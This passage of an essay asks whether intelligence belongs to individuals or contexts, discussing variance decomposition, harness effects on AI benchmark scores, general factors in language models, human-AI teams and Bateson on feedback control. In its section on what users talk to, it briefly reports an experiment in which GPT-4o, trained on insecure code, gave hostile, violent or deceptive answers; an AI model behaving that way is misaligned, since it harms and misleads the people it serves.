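An employer who sees the student's exam result may want to know how much of her performance will carry over to a job with different tools and colleagues. On the individual view, most of it should carry over. Barack and Jaegle would expect the answer to depend on the job. We can test these expectations by putting a group of people or machines through the same set of contexts and comparing their scores.

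### Two trainees and two programs

Suppose two trainees at a bank, A and B, each do a set of calculations with one program and a similar set with another. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| B, first case | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| A, second case | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B, second case | 50 | 70 | 60 |

In the first case, A beats B by 20 points with either program, so A's lead doesn't depend on the program. The four scores average 60. To divide up the variation, we square each score's distance from 60, so that distances above and below the average don't cancel out. The squares are 400, 0, 0 and 400, which add up to 800. The trainees average 70 and 50, each 10 points from 60. If every score equalled the trainee's average, the squares would add up to 4 × 10² = 400, so differences between the trainees account for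 half of the variation. The programs also average 70 and 50, so differences between them account for the other half.

In the second case, the squares are 400, 400, 100 and 100, a total of 1,000. Both trainees average 60, so differences between them account for none of the total. The programs average 65 and 55, so differences between them account for 4 × 5² = 100, or 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent is *interaction*, which comes from particular pairings of trainee and program. A is much better with the first program and B with the second, so which trainee is better depends on the program they use.

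### Bricks and mortar

In the first case, there would be no score if either A or the software were missing. There is therefore no unique way to divide A's 80 points between them, and we can't conclude that half belong to each. The geneticist Lewontin (1974) illustrated this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one only makes the mortar and the other only lays the bricks, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick doesn't tell us how much of the wall each man built.

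Geneticists tried to avoid this problem by dividing up the differences between people instead of any one person's height or test score. Lewontin replied that this answers a different question, and that the shares depend on which people and surroundings happen to be in the sample. In our second case, a bank that used only the first program would find that all the variation was between trainees and think A was much more able. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. If the bank replaced B with someone exactly like A, the trainees would no longer differ, but the average squared distance from 60 would rise from 250 to 400.

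Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects add up, as in our first case, the analysis does reveal something general, because A leads B by the same amount whichever program they use. The percentage, however, still depends on which programs are compared. Suppose the bank adds a third, very bad program, with which A scores 20 and B scores 0. A still leads by 20 points with every program, but the trainees' share of the variation falls from 50 to about 14 per cent.

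*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that we can't give either genes or environment special credit for a single trait. One of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but the paper argues that analysis of variance, the usual statistical method, measures this badly. So with real scores, it is safer to ask whether those who lead in one context also lead in others than to rely on the exact share of variation assigned to each factor.

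### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan their moves. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players, so the test rewards quick learning, much as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

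Those were the best scores with each harness, and they came from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize also published the results at each setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differed mainly in what the model could keep from one move to the next. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning and used *compaction*, which shortens a long history so the model can keep using it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed without these features. The harness discarded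 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the harness that makes its models look better, but ARC Prize itself ran the tests of Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol got that score with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in the same harness.

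Astra's score therefore depends on the harness, though its lead over Sol may hold across harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra was about 55 points ahead. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored 98.6 per cent at the maximum setting and Sol 38.3, a gap of about 60 points. The second comparison is rough because Sol's figure comes from OpenAI's own runs on a different set of games.

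An individualist can say that the standard harness masked Astra's ability. If someone wiped a woman's memory of her reasoning after every move, she would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and we wouldn't call her less intelligent. This seems a fair description, since the adapter gave Astra back its own thoughts. But the model's weights were the same in both tests, and the surrounding software kept the record of those thoughts. Anyone who counts that record as part of Astra already accepts something like the claim made about Otto's notebook, that an external record can be part of a mind.

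ARC Prize will publish both scores and treats them as measures of different things. One compares models through the same simple interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

### Many models and many harnesses

Measuring how often leads persist requires comparing more than two models. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran each of five language models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, screening patients for trial eligibility and resolving refused insurance claims in a browser.

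On average, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in scores, the harness for 12 per cent and the interaction between them for another 12. The remaining 18 per cent was variation between repeated runs of the same model and harness. The harness mattered most for finding facts in patient histories, where it and the interaction together explained 40 per cent. No harness was best for every model. On clinical calculations, three of the models scored highest with Hermes, while the other two each did best with another harness. Most leads were small, and the best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 cases.

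Much of the harness's effect was on whether the model gave an answer at all. For calculations and patient histories, the share of runs in which the same model gave an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. That fits the individual view, on which a bad harness keeps a model from showing an ability it has, as a fever might keep a student from showing what they know in an exam.

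We can't tell from these percentages which features of a harness matter. *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor, 2006) criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring statistical effects with measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from the effects to the factors. Wang and colleagues tested specific factors by building a simple harness and removing one feature at a time. Without a tool for keeping a plan, the model GPT-OSS-120B did 18 percentage points worse on the browser tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B's average stayed the same. The tool's value therefore seems to depend on the model, as Barack and Jaegle would expect.

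An experiment with scientific tasks found a much smaller role for the harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying chemicals. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that the paper's statistical model explained, and the harness for 1.5 per cent. But the experiment compared only two harnesses, both of which ran a model in a fairly simple loop of actions and results. By Lewontin's argument, the small share may mean that harnesses matter little or that these two were very similar.

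Chance also makes small studies hard to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports on three models in four harnesses, with 15 customer service tasks for each combination of model and harness. One model's success rate differed by as much as 27 percentage points between harnesses. But when the researchers reran one combination without changing anything, its success rate rose from 73 to 87 per cent, about half that gap.

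### Ranking models or ranking pairs

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how far we can trust rankings from such tests, on a scale from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (the ranking would stay the same in new but similar conditions). On nine benchmarks, rankings of model-harness pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone, based on the same results, scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

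The formula explains the gap. With a very large number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + I/n)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance from interaction, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and I are both 4, two harnesses give 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, and eight give 4 / (4 + 0.5) = 0.89. Adding yet more tasks changes neither figure. For a ranking of pairs, the interaction counts as a real difference between the things being ranked, so with enough tasks the reliability approaches 1.

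In the second case at the bank, which is the extreme, the trainees have the same average, so M is 0 and a ranking of them is worthless however many calculations they do. A ranking of the four pairs of trainee and program could still be perfectly reliable. The interaction is error if the bank wants to rank trainees but information if it wants to rank pairs, and the bank can't tell from the scores which it should rank.

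Hardy and colleagues also found that part of a model's performance carries over from one benchmark to another. They estimated how good each model was after allowing for the effects of harnesses and benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with rankings on four benchmarks left out of the estimate. The average agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for a ranking based on simple average scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

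### Models that are good at everything

Like Spearman's schoolchildren, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a general factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

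David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, got an even higher figure in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In his analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human studies.

These figures probably exaggerate how far the models share one ability. Krakauer notes that developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, so a sample spanning several years contains old models that are bad at everything and new ones that are good at everything. Height and vocabulary would also correlate in a sample of children aged two to twelve. The models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers know which benchmarks people will use. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor's share was 92 per cent among models from 2023 to early 2024 and 64 per cent among models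 from late 2024 on. The drop could mean that models have begun to specialise, but the later group contained only four models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, a second only test 1, and a third only test 2. The first model's results indicate how much harder one test is than the other, so we can compare the other two models. With hundreds of results, a computer can estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and places all other models relative to these two.

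Such a scale isn't evidence of a single ability, because the method gives each model one number whether or not the model has a single ability. Similar rankings from different collections of results are better evidence. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated scores from 30 benchmarks, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The two rankings may share some underlying results, though, which would make their agreement less impressive.

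A more important limit is that the general factor shows only that success carries over between *tasks*, not between harnesses. A model could do well on every benchmark because its harness suits it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) addresses this more directly by estimating the ability of 38 models twice, first from results with many different harnesses and then from results with one fixed harness. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.974. Some agreement was inevitable, though, because the first set of results includes the second and there were only about three harnesses per model.

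### People working with AI

If a person's ability were the same with an AI system as without one, we could predict how well the two would perform together from how well each performs alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

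Combining a person's judgments with a machine's can fail to help even when each is right in cases that the other gets wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI system in 80, and the doctor is right in 15 of the 20 cases that the system gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 95 times, but someone who knew only their overall records would do best to believe the system every time, and would be right 80 times. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes earlier proofs that a team generally can't beat its better member if it considers only overall accuracy.

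Knowing when to believe a machine may therefore be a skill in itself, which people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments in the meta-analysis. Teams seemed to do somewhat better when people found out afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also got this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. These comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

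*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann measured how well each person solved problems alone and with an AI system. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI fitted the results clearly better than a model with a single ability. People's *theory of mind*, their capacity to work out what others know and want, predicted how well they did with the AI but not how well they did alone. The people who benefited most on problems the AI could solve also tended to benefit most on problems it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80, so the best collaborators weren't simply letting the AI answer for them.

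This is a reason to doubt that solo scores predict how well someone works with AI, but the ability can still belong to the person. Someone who works well with AI on two different types of problem seems to use the same skill on both. They need an AI system to show that skill, just as a pianist needs a piano.

To find out how much depends on the pairing, researchers would have to test each person with several AI systems and each system with several people, as Wang and colleagues did with models and harnesses. If one person did best with a blunt system and another with a patient one, that would be an interaction between person and system. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) claims that matching people with AI personalities produces such an effect. Each person might also have a general skill, which would show in their average performance across systems.

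### From scores to bearers

The individual view is better supported if differences between agents explain most of the variation in scores and the agents who lead in one context also lead in new ones. A large interaction between agent and context would most help Barack and Jaegle. A large effect of context alone would not be enough, because a quiet room that adds 20 points to everyone's score doesn't change the ranking. A supporter of distributed cognition would look for teams that keep doing well while their members change, and someone who thinks intelligence is response-dependent would expect scores to vary with who is judging. These results would matter little to enactivists, because they object that a language model has no life to lose, and no pattern of scores would change that.

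So far, the evidence mostly suggests that a language model's ability carries over from one harness to another, although a harness can hide that ability or change how much a particular feature helps. Wang and colleagues' figure of 58 per cent is the best single indication of the model's share, but Lewontin's warning applies, and other models and harnesses would give a different figure. Nobody has yet published results for enough pairings of people with AI systems to tell whether a person's ability carries over in the same way.

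But neither pattern would settle what has the intelligence. In the first case at the bank, A's lead is the same with both programs, and an individualist will call it A's own. Barack and Jaegle can reply that A never scored a point without a program, and that having the same voltage in every circuit doesn't enable a battery to light a bulb alone. In the second case, the interaction seems to favour Barack and Jaegle, but an individualist can say that A has two abilities, a strong one with the first program and a weak one with the second, and that both are A's.

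Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the calculation also depends on what we count as an agent. Krsteski and colleagues count a model and its harness as one agent, as Anthropic does. If we treat the bank the same way, the second case has four agents, with scores of 80, 40, 50 and 70. All of the variation is now between agents, with none from interaction, although the scores have not changed.

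## What follows for calling machines intelligent

Someone who gets an answer about compound interest from a chatbot may say that "it" is intelligent. "It" could mean the trained model (a file of numbers), a computer running that file, that one conversation, the model with its harness, a group of agents that share the work, or the company that runs them all. These have different abilities, so we need to pick one before asking whether it is intelligent.

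### Which machine?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He sets aside whether language models have real beliefs and attributes *quasi-beliefs* to them. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet, in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

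Chalmers looks for something virtual that the user could be talking to, because he thinks neither the model nor the hardware fits. A model is an abstract thing that need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently with different users. The hardware can change between replies, with one coming from New York and the next from Texas, and a single chip can serve many users at once. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* uses his example of an Amazon shopping cart to argue that a thing spread over many servers can still be real.

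Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a series of running models in which each takes over the conversation's history from the last. He prefers it to another virtual candidate, the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware, because a company may switch models halfway through. The user still seems to be talking to the same thing after a switch, for instance from a fast model to one that reasons for longer.

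Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that switching models during a conversation matters more than switching servers. A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It stores internal records of each token and uses them to produce the next. At the 101st token, the model Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier ones, 8 in each of its 80 layers for each of the 100 previous tokens. Some of these records resemble plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that a pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of the new line. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model rebuilds almost identical records from the transcript, whereas a different model has to build its own and might end the line with "habit".

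The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting partner in the conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored records also connect the steps. But a server can rebuild those records from the transcript and the weights, so perhaps Birch's two links were stronger than he thought.

The argument so far concerns beliefs and plans, and abilities may belong to something else. The ability to work out compound interest exists before and after any one conversation. Thousands of conversations may show it at once, and what they have in common is the model. A model that plays a villain for one user and a tutor for another may express opposite views about crime, but it can do the same sum for both. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of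 insecure code. It then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. The training had changed the model's character, but nothing suggests that it had removed the ability to multiply.

A file of weights on a disk still doesn't answer questions, so Chalmers's first objection stands. An individualist can say that each running copy has the ability because it uses those weights, just as every key cut to the same pattern opens the same lock.

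Other abilities have to be attributed to something larger than the model. A model can't book a flight without a harness, the software that connects it to outside tools, and several agents may divide up a job that none of them could finish in time alone. Even the company is a candidate, because it can replace the model overnight while its customers go on getting good answers. The company's service is then the common factor in those answers, just as the Navy's organisation was when the sailors changed.

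### Six accounts and three cases

The table shows what has the intelligence in three cases, according to each account. In the first, a model without tools answers the question about compound interest. In the second, an agent books the flight to Lisbon through its harness. In the third, a researcher suspects that patients who dropped out of a drug trial have distorted its results. A model writes a program to check, the researcher notices that the program mishandles missing data, and the model corrects it.

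| Account | Model answering alone | Agent booking a flight | Researcher with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The model, if its ability is general enough | The model, with the harness as its equipment | The researcher, and perhaps the model, separately |
| Extended | The model in its context | The model with the harness | The researcher with the model |
| Distributed | The process from question to answer | The whole booking process | The pair and their records |
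| Response-dependent | The model, if it convinces average judges | Whatever the judges are questioning | The researcher, or the pair if judges question them as one |
| Enactivist | Nothing | Nothing | The researcher |
| Field | Nobody owns it | Nobody owns it | Nobody owns it |

In the first case, the individualist's verdict depends on the definition of intelligence. A model that can discuss law, write programs and adjust to corrections plausibly has Coelho Mollo's four features, but Chollet would also ask how much practice it needed. In the second case, an individualist who counts the harness as part of the agent will credit the whole agent, as Anthropic does in its evaluations.

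Extended intelligence gives an odd result for harnesses. Under Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition, something that helps with every type of task is only a support, like oxygen. The flight search tool therefore belongs to the intelligent system, but the software that keeps the model's notes from one step to the next does not, because the model needs it for almost everything. Yet software of the second kind made most of the difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In the third case, Barack and Jaegle's method requires choosing an agent first but gives no basis for the choice. We could start with the researcher and treat the model as her context, or start with the model and treat her as its context.

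Supporters of distributed cognition start with the task, so they don't have to choose between the researcher and the program. They would follow the missing data from the patients' files through the program to the researcher's screen and treat the whole sequence as one process. On the response-dependent account, the verdict depends on how we set up the test. If an interrogator exchanges messages with a researcher who is secretly consulting the model, the interrogator is unknowingly judging the pair.

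Enactivists have no more reason to call the agent intelligent than the model alone, because a harness doesn't give it anything to lose. The researcher does have something to lose, because she has a life of her own and a practice with standards she cares about.

Even if nobody owns intelligence, it doesn't follow that machines take part in it. Averroes held that the shared intellect works on images from a person's senses and imagination, and a model that handles only text presumably has no such images. Bohm and Krishnamurti would probably call the model's answer thought rather than intelligence, because they regarded thought as the working of memory.

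### The symmetry argument

If needing a context is enough to show that a language model isn't intelligent in itself, it shows the same about the student. People sometimes deny that a model is intelligent because it can do nothing without electricity and software, and because its answers depend on text that people wrote. But the student can do nothing without air, and she couldn't have passed her exam without a language, a number system and teachers.

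Barack and Jaegle accept this and conclude that neither people nor AI systems are intelligent by themselves, but that both can be intelligent in a context. This doesn't make a person and a machine equally intelligent, since one agent in its context may do far better at a given task than another. An individualist can also accept that people and machines both need a context, but draw the opposite conclusion, that needing one doesn't prevent an agent from being intelligent itself.

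*Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist* starts from similar premises. It argues that the line between natural and artificial is unreliable, and that intelligence is probably a property of whole environments or systems. Its title adapts the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's remark that "the woman does not exist". But if intelligence belongs to whole systems, then human intelligence, understood as something inside each person, doesn't exist either. The premise about the natural and the artificial may even support calling machines intelligent. A diamond grown in a laboratory is artificial but still a diamond, unlike a glass imitation. If "artificial" marks no important difference, we have one less reason to treat machine intelligence as an imitation.

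The paper also says that arguments about AI as a threat assume that intelligence is an inherent property of separate things. Some may, but they don't need to. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether the intelligence behind it belongs to the program or to a larger system.

Anyone who denies intelligence to machines but grants it to people needs a difference other than dependence, and needs to avoid special pleading, or exempting one's own case from a rule without a reason. One check is to state the rule without mentioning people or machines, then apply it to people in unusual situations. A rule that excludes anything that only recombines what others taught it would exclude many good students. If the rule instead excludes anything that does nothing until someone starts it, it would exclude a patient under anaesthetic, or at least require us to explain why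 her abilities survive until she wakes.

Enactivists pass this check. They hold that only something that keeps itself going can make sense of its world. A patient on a ventilator depends on machines and nurses, but her cells go on rebuilding themselves, so the rule still includes her. The drawback is that it also includes bacteria, which many people would consider less intelligent than a chatbot.

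Adams and Aizawa also have a general rule that cognitive states must have meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. It is harder to say whether this rule excludes language models. The word "rabbit" has its meaning by convention, but no convention determined which pattern inside Claude would stand for it. They could reply that the pattern has meaning only because of how people use the word, but then they would have to explain why the same isn't true of the thoughts of someone who has only read about rabbits.

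The Vatican's position is internally consistent, because it rests on a claim about the human soul that doesn't depend on how well machines perform. But someone who doesn't share that belief has no independent way to check who has such a soul. Chollet's rule about efficient learning applies to everyone, but it separates humans from machines only by degree, and engineers can narrow that gap.

The remaining accounts provide little principled basis for excluding machines. On Proudfoot's version of the response-dependent account, success in the imitation game is enough for a machine to count as intelligent. Supporters of distributed cognition already count charts and logbooks as parts of a thinking system, so they can hardly object to a part because it was manufactured.

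### Agency without intelligence

In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence. In his view, engineers have made machines that can complete tasks successfully without needing to be intelligent. His older example is the dishwasher. Designers built a box in which hot water and a timer are enough to clean plates, rather than a robot that scrubs them at a sink as a person does. Floridi thinks we similarly adapt much of the world to suit our machines, which then succeed in it without understanding anything.

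Barack and Jaegle could accept nearly all of this description of the dishwasher but would draw a different conclusion. If intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, the box with its plates has a little of it. Floridi reserves the word for something closer to understanding, so much of their disagreement is about which sense of "intelligence" to use. His claim is also close to what Dennett called "competence without comprehension".

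The symmetry argument applies here too, because people also arrange their surroundings so that they need to understand less. The student's calculator does the multiplication for her, and a printed form reduces how much law a clerk needs to know. Floridi needs to show that people usually understand what they are doing and that a language model doing the same thing never does. He says the models work on the form of text rather than its meaning. That is a claim about what happens inside them, so evidence such as the early pattern for "rabbit" bears on it, although one pattern is far from showing that a model understands a poem.

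In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) also decline to attribute agency to current AI systems. They call systems built on language models *agentic*, meaning that they give an impression of agency, and reserve *agential* for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves. They say that arguably only living things qualify at present. They also point out that agents are hard to define, since some formal definitions include thermostats or even soap bubbles.

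They argue that talk of a model's "beliefs" or "planning" adds nothing to the mathematics of what it computes. We could say the same of people, because talk of a woman's beliefs adds nothing to the chemistry of her nerve cells. Such talk is still useful, as Dennett argued, because it lets us predict what she will do. Gardner and Baulin's point about self-production is stronger because it identifies a difference between people and current machines.

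### Whether general intelligence is possible

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can. Barack and Jaegle argue that AGI in the strict sense is impossible, and that the idea of a truly general system is incoherent unless "general" is qualified. They say that no task is general, and that even a very large set of tests is one particular task, that of getting a high average score on the set. An agent that succeeds at many things in the environment it has adapted to may succeed at almost nothing elsewhere.

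The claim about tests is true but proves less than it seems to. Every exam asks only particular questions, yet we take a good result as evidence about questions that weren't on it. Success on varied and unfamiliar tests is therefore some evidence of general ability, although the tests can't cover everything.

They are more convincing about AGI in the strict sense. No agent can do well at every possible task in every possible context, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But most people who talk about AGI mean something more modest. OpenAI, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition specifies a range of tasks and a standard of comparison, so it isn't incoherent.

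Barack and Jaegle consider the objection that a machine might one day beat the smartest person at everything people now do. They reply that building such a machine would change the context, bringing new technology and culture. People in that later context would have the machine as part of their surroundings, as George has his automated factory, so it is unfair to compare the machine with people as they are today.

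People with new tools can do new things, but the reply doesn't show that they would keep up with the machine. We can make the comparison within C′, between people who use the machine and the machine working without them. Chess is a similar case. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong player with a program could beat a program alone, but programs are now so good that the player adds little. If the same happened in most work, Barack and Jaegle could still say that the machine needs a context, but they could no longer use the change of context to explain away its lead.

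The results of 2026 don't affect the strict claim, because no list of successes covers every possible task, but they are relevant to Barack and Jaegle's premise that an agent's performance will generally not carry over to a new context. GPT-6 Astra learnt nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, which is evidence against a broad version of that premise, though its need for a suitable harness somewhat supports the premise. Wang and colleagues' medical tests gave similarly mixed evidence.

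Barack and Jaegle can fairly add that all these contexts are much alike, with reliable electricity, text in human languages and tasks that people designed. Astra could not have made an axe in Fred's valley in the Middle Palaeolithic. Barack and Jaegle are still right that anyone who calls a system general should say for which tasks and in what surroundings, but their argument gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people at the tasks people care about.

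### One intelligence or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes among AI researchers to a usually unspoken disagreement between *realists* and *pluralists* about intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover and that we can use to rank all intelligent systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, which we can understand only in their own contexts and can't rank on one scale.

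Desert ants get home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well in a desert with no landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A realist may say that the ant and a hiker with a map have found different solutions to the same problem, while a pluralist says that they have different problems. The two sides would also do research differently.

| Matter | Realists | Pluralists |
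|---|---|---|
| What to build | One model for many tasks | Specialised systems |
| How to test | An overall score | Separate tests for each area |
| Steady improvement as models grow | Progress towards general intelligence | Better results on the tests we chose |
| Failures | Engineering problems to fix | Signs of a different kind of cognition |
| Main danger | A superintelligent machine | Particular harms, such as bias in criminal justice |
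| Regulation | By what a system can do | By where people use it |

The two columns are useful for spotting assumptions, but people needn't accept either one whole. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge intermediate positions and say that their "realism" combines two claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Someone who thinks each person or machine has a real profile of many abilities accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Neither column settles what has the intelligence, because the many abilities could belong to individuals, to agents in contexts or to groups.

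Oldenburg and colleagues concede that pluralism has a drawback. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists may do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficiently it works in its surroundings.

The success of general-purpose models supports the realists' view of what to build, since one model now writes programs, translates and answers medical questions. It doesn't show that these abilities are one thing, because a single model could have many abilities with little in common. Some of the failures that Oldenburg and colleagues cite for pluralism, such as trouble working out what other people know, come from tests published in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

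The link between these views and worry about danger is looser than the table suggests. A pluralist, who doesn't believe in a general scale of intelligence, can still worry about a machine that is extremely good at one dangerous task, such as breaking into computers. Lawmakers don't have to choose between the views either. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation by use, but the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable. If researchers publish a model's score on every task, with the harness they used, realists can combine the scores into one number and pluralists can keep them separate.

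## Whether one part of a feedback system can be in charge of the rest

People will want to know whether they can be in charge of a machine, however it scores on tests. In "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971), Gregory Bateson, who found mind in whole circuits such as a woodcutter, his axe and the tree, argued that no part of a system with feedback can have *unilateral control*, which means influencing the rest without being influenced by it. *Cybernetics* is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His argument seems to rule out people being in charge of a machine, regardless of which machine it is.

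### The governor and the drinker

A steam engine's governor has spinning arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage lets in less steam. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the linkage lets in more. Bateson's *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* describes this as a ring of causes in which, at one point, an increase in one thing reduces the next. Without such a point, a faster engine would let in more steam and run faster still.

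Bateson thought "governor" was a misleading name for the device that regulates an engine's speed. The device only detects how far the engine is from its intended speed and passes the difference on to the valve. Its behaviour depends on the engine's speed, which in turn depends on what the governor did a moment earlier. Whether the engine settles, swings between fast and slow, or runs away depends on how long effects take to travel round the loop and how strongly each part responds to the one before. The governor controls neither factor. Bateson held that a person who governs a social system works under the same limits. For example, a head teacher who changes the timetable after seeing the exam results is partly responding to the effects of her own earlier changes.

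Bateson's essay is mainly about alcoholism. A drinker who sees himself as the captain of his soul tries to control his drinking through willpower. Bateson thought this was bound to fail, because the will is part of the system it is meant to control. Once the drinker has shown that he can stay sober, sobriety is no longer a challenge, so he relaxes and risks a drink. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol. Bateson saw this more as correcting a false belief about the self than as surrendering.

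### A greenhouse at 10 degrees

Nobody can deny that feedback affects every part of a loop. To see whether it also prevents control, we can work through the simplest case. A gardener has a machine that can heat or cool her greenhouse, and she sets it to r = 10 degrees. Without the machine, the greenhouse would be at d = 5 degrees, where d stands for the disturbance, mainly the weather. The machine measures the gap between the goal and the actual temperature, p, and adds G degrees for each degree of gap. So

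p = d + G(r − p)

and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

The table shows where the temperature settles on an ordinary night and on a frosty one.

| Strength of the machine | Ordinary night (d = 5) | Frosty night (d = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 5 | −5 |
| G = 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| G = 100 | 9.95 | 9.85 |

At G = 100, the frost makes the machine add 14.85 degrees instead of 4.95, but the greenhouse is only 0.1 degrees colder. If the gardener changes the goal to 20 on an ordinary night, the temperature rises to 19.85. The greenhouse's temperature therefore depends mainly on the goal, while the weather changes how hard the machine works to reach it.

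Bateson's argument therefore refutes unilateral control, but not control in general. Being open to influence is part of how control works. A driver keeps her car in its lane by adjusting the steering wheel in response to the wind and the road. If she held the wheel still, she would soon run off the road.

The argument also applies only to being in charge in the sense of steering outcomes. A ship's captain changes course when the crew report shallow water, but she still has the authority to give the order and is accountable for it if the ship runs aground.

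### Delays and drifting goals

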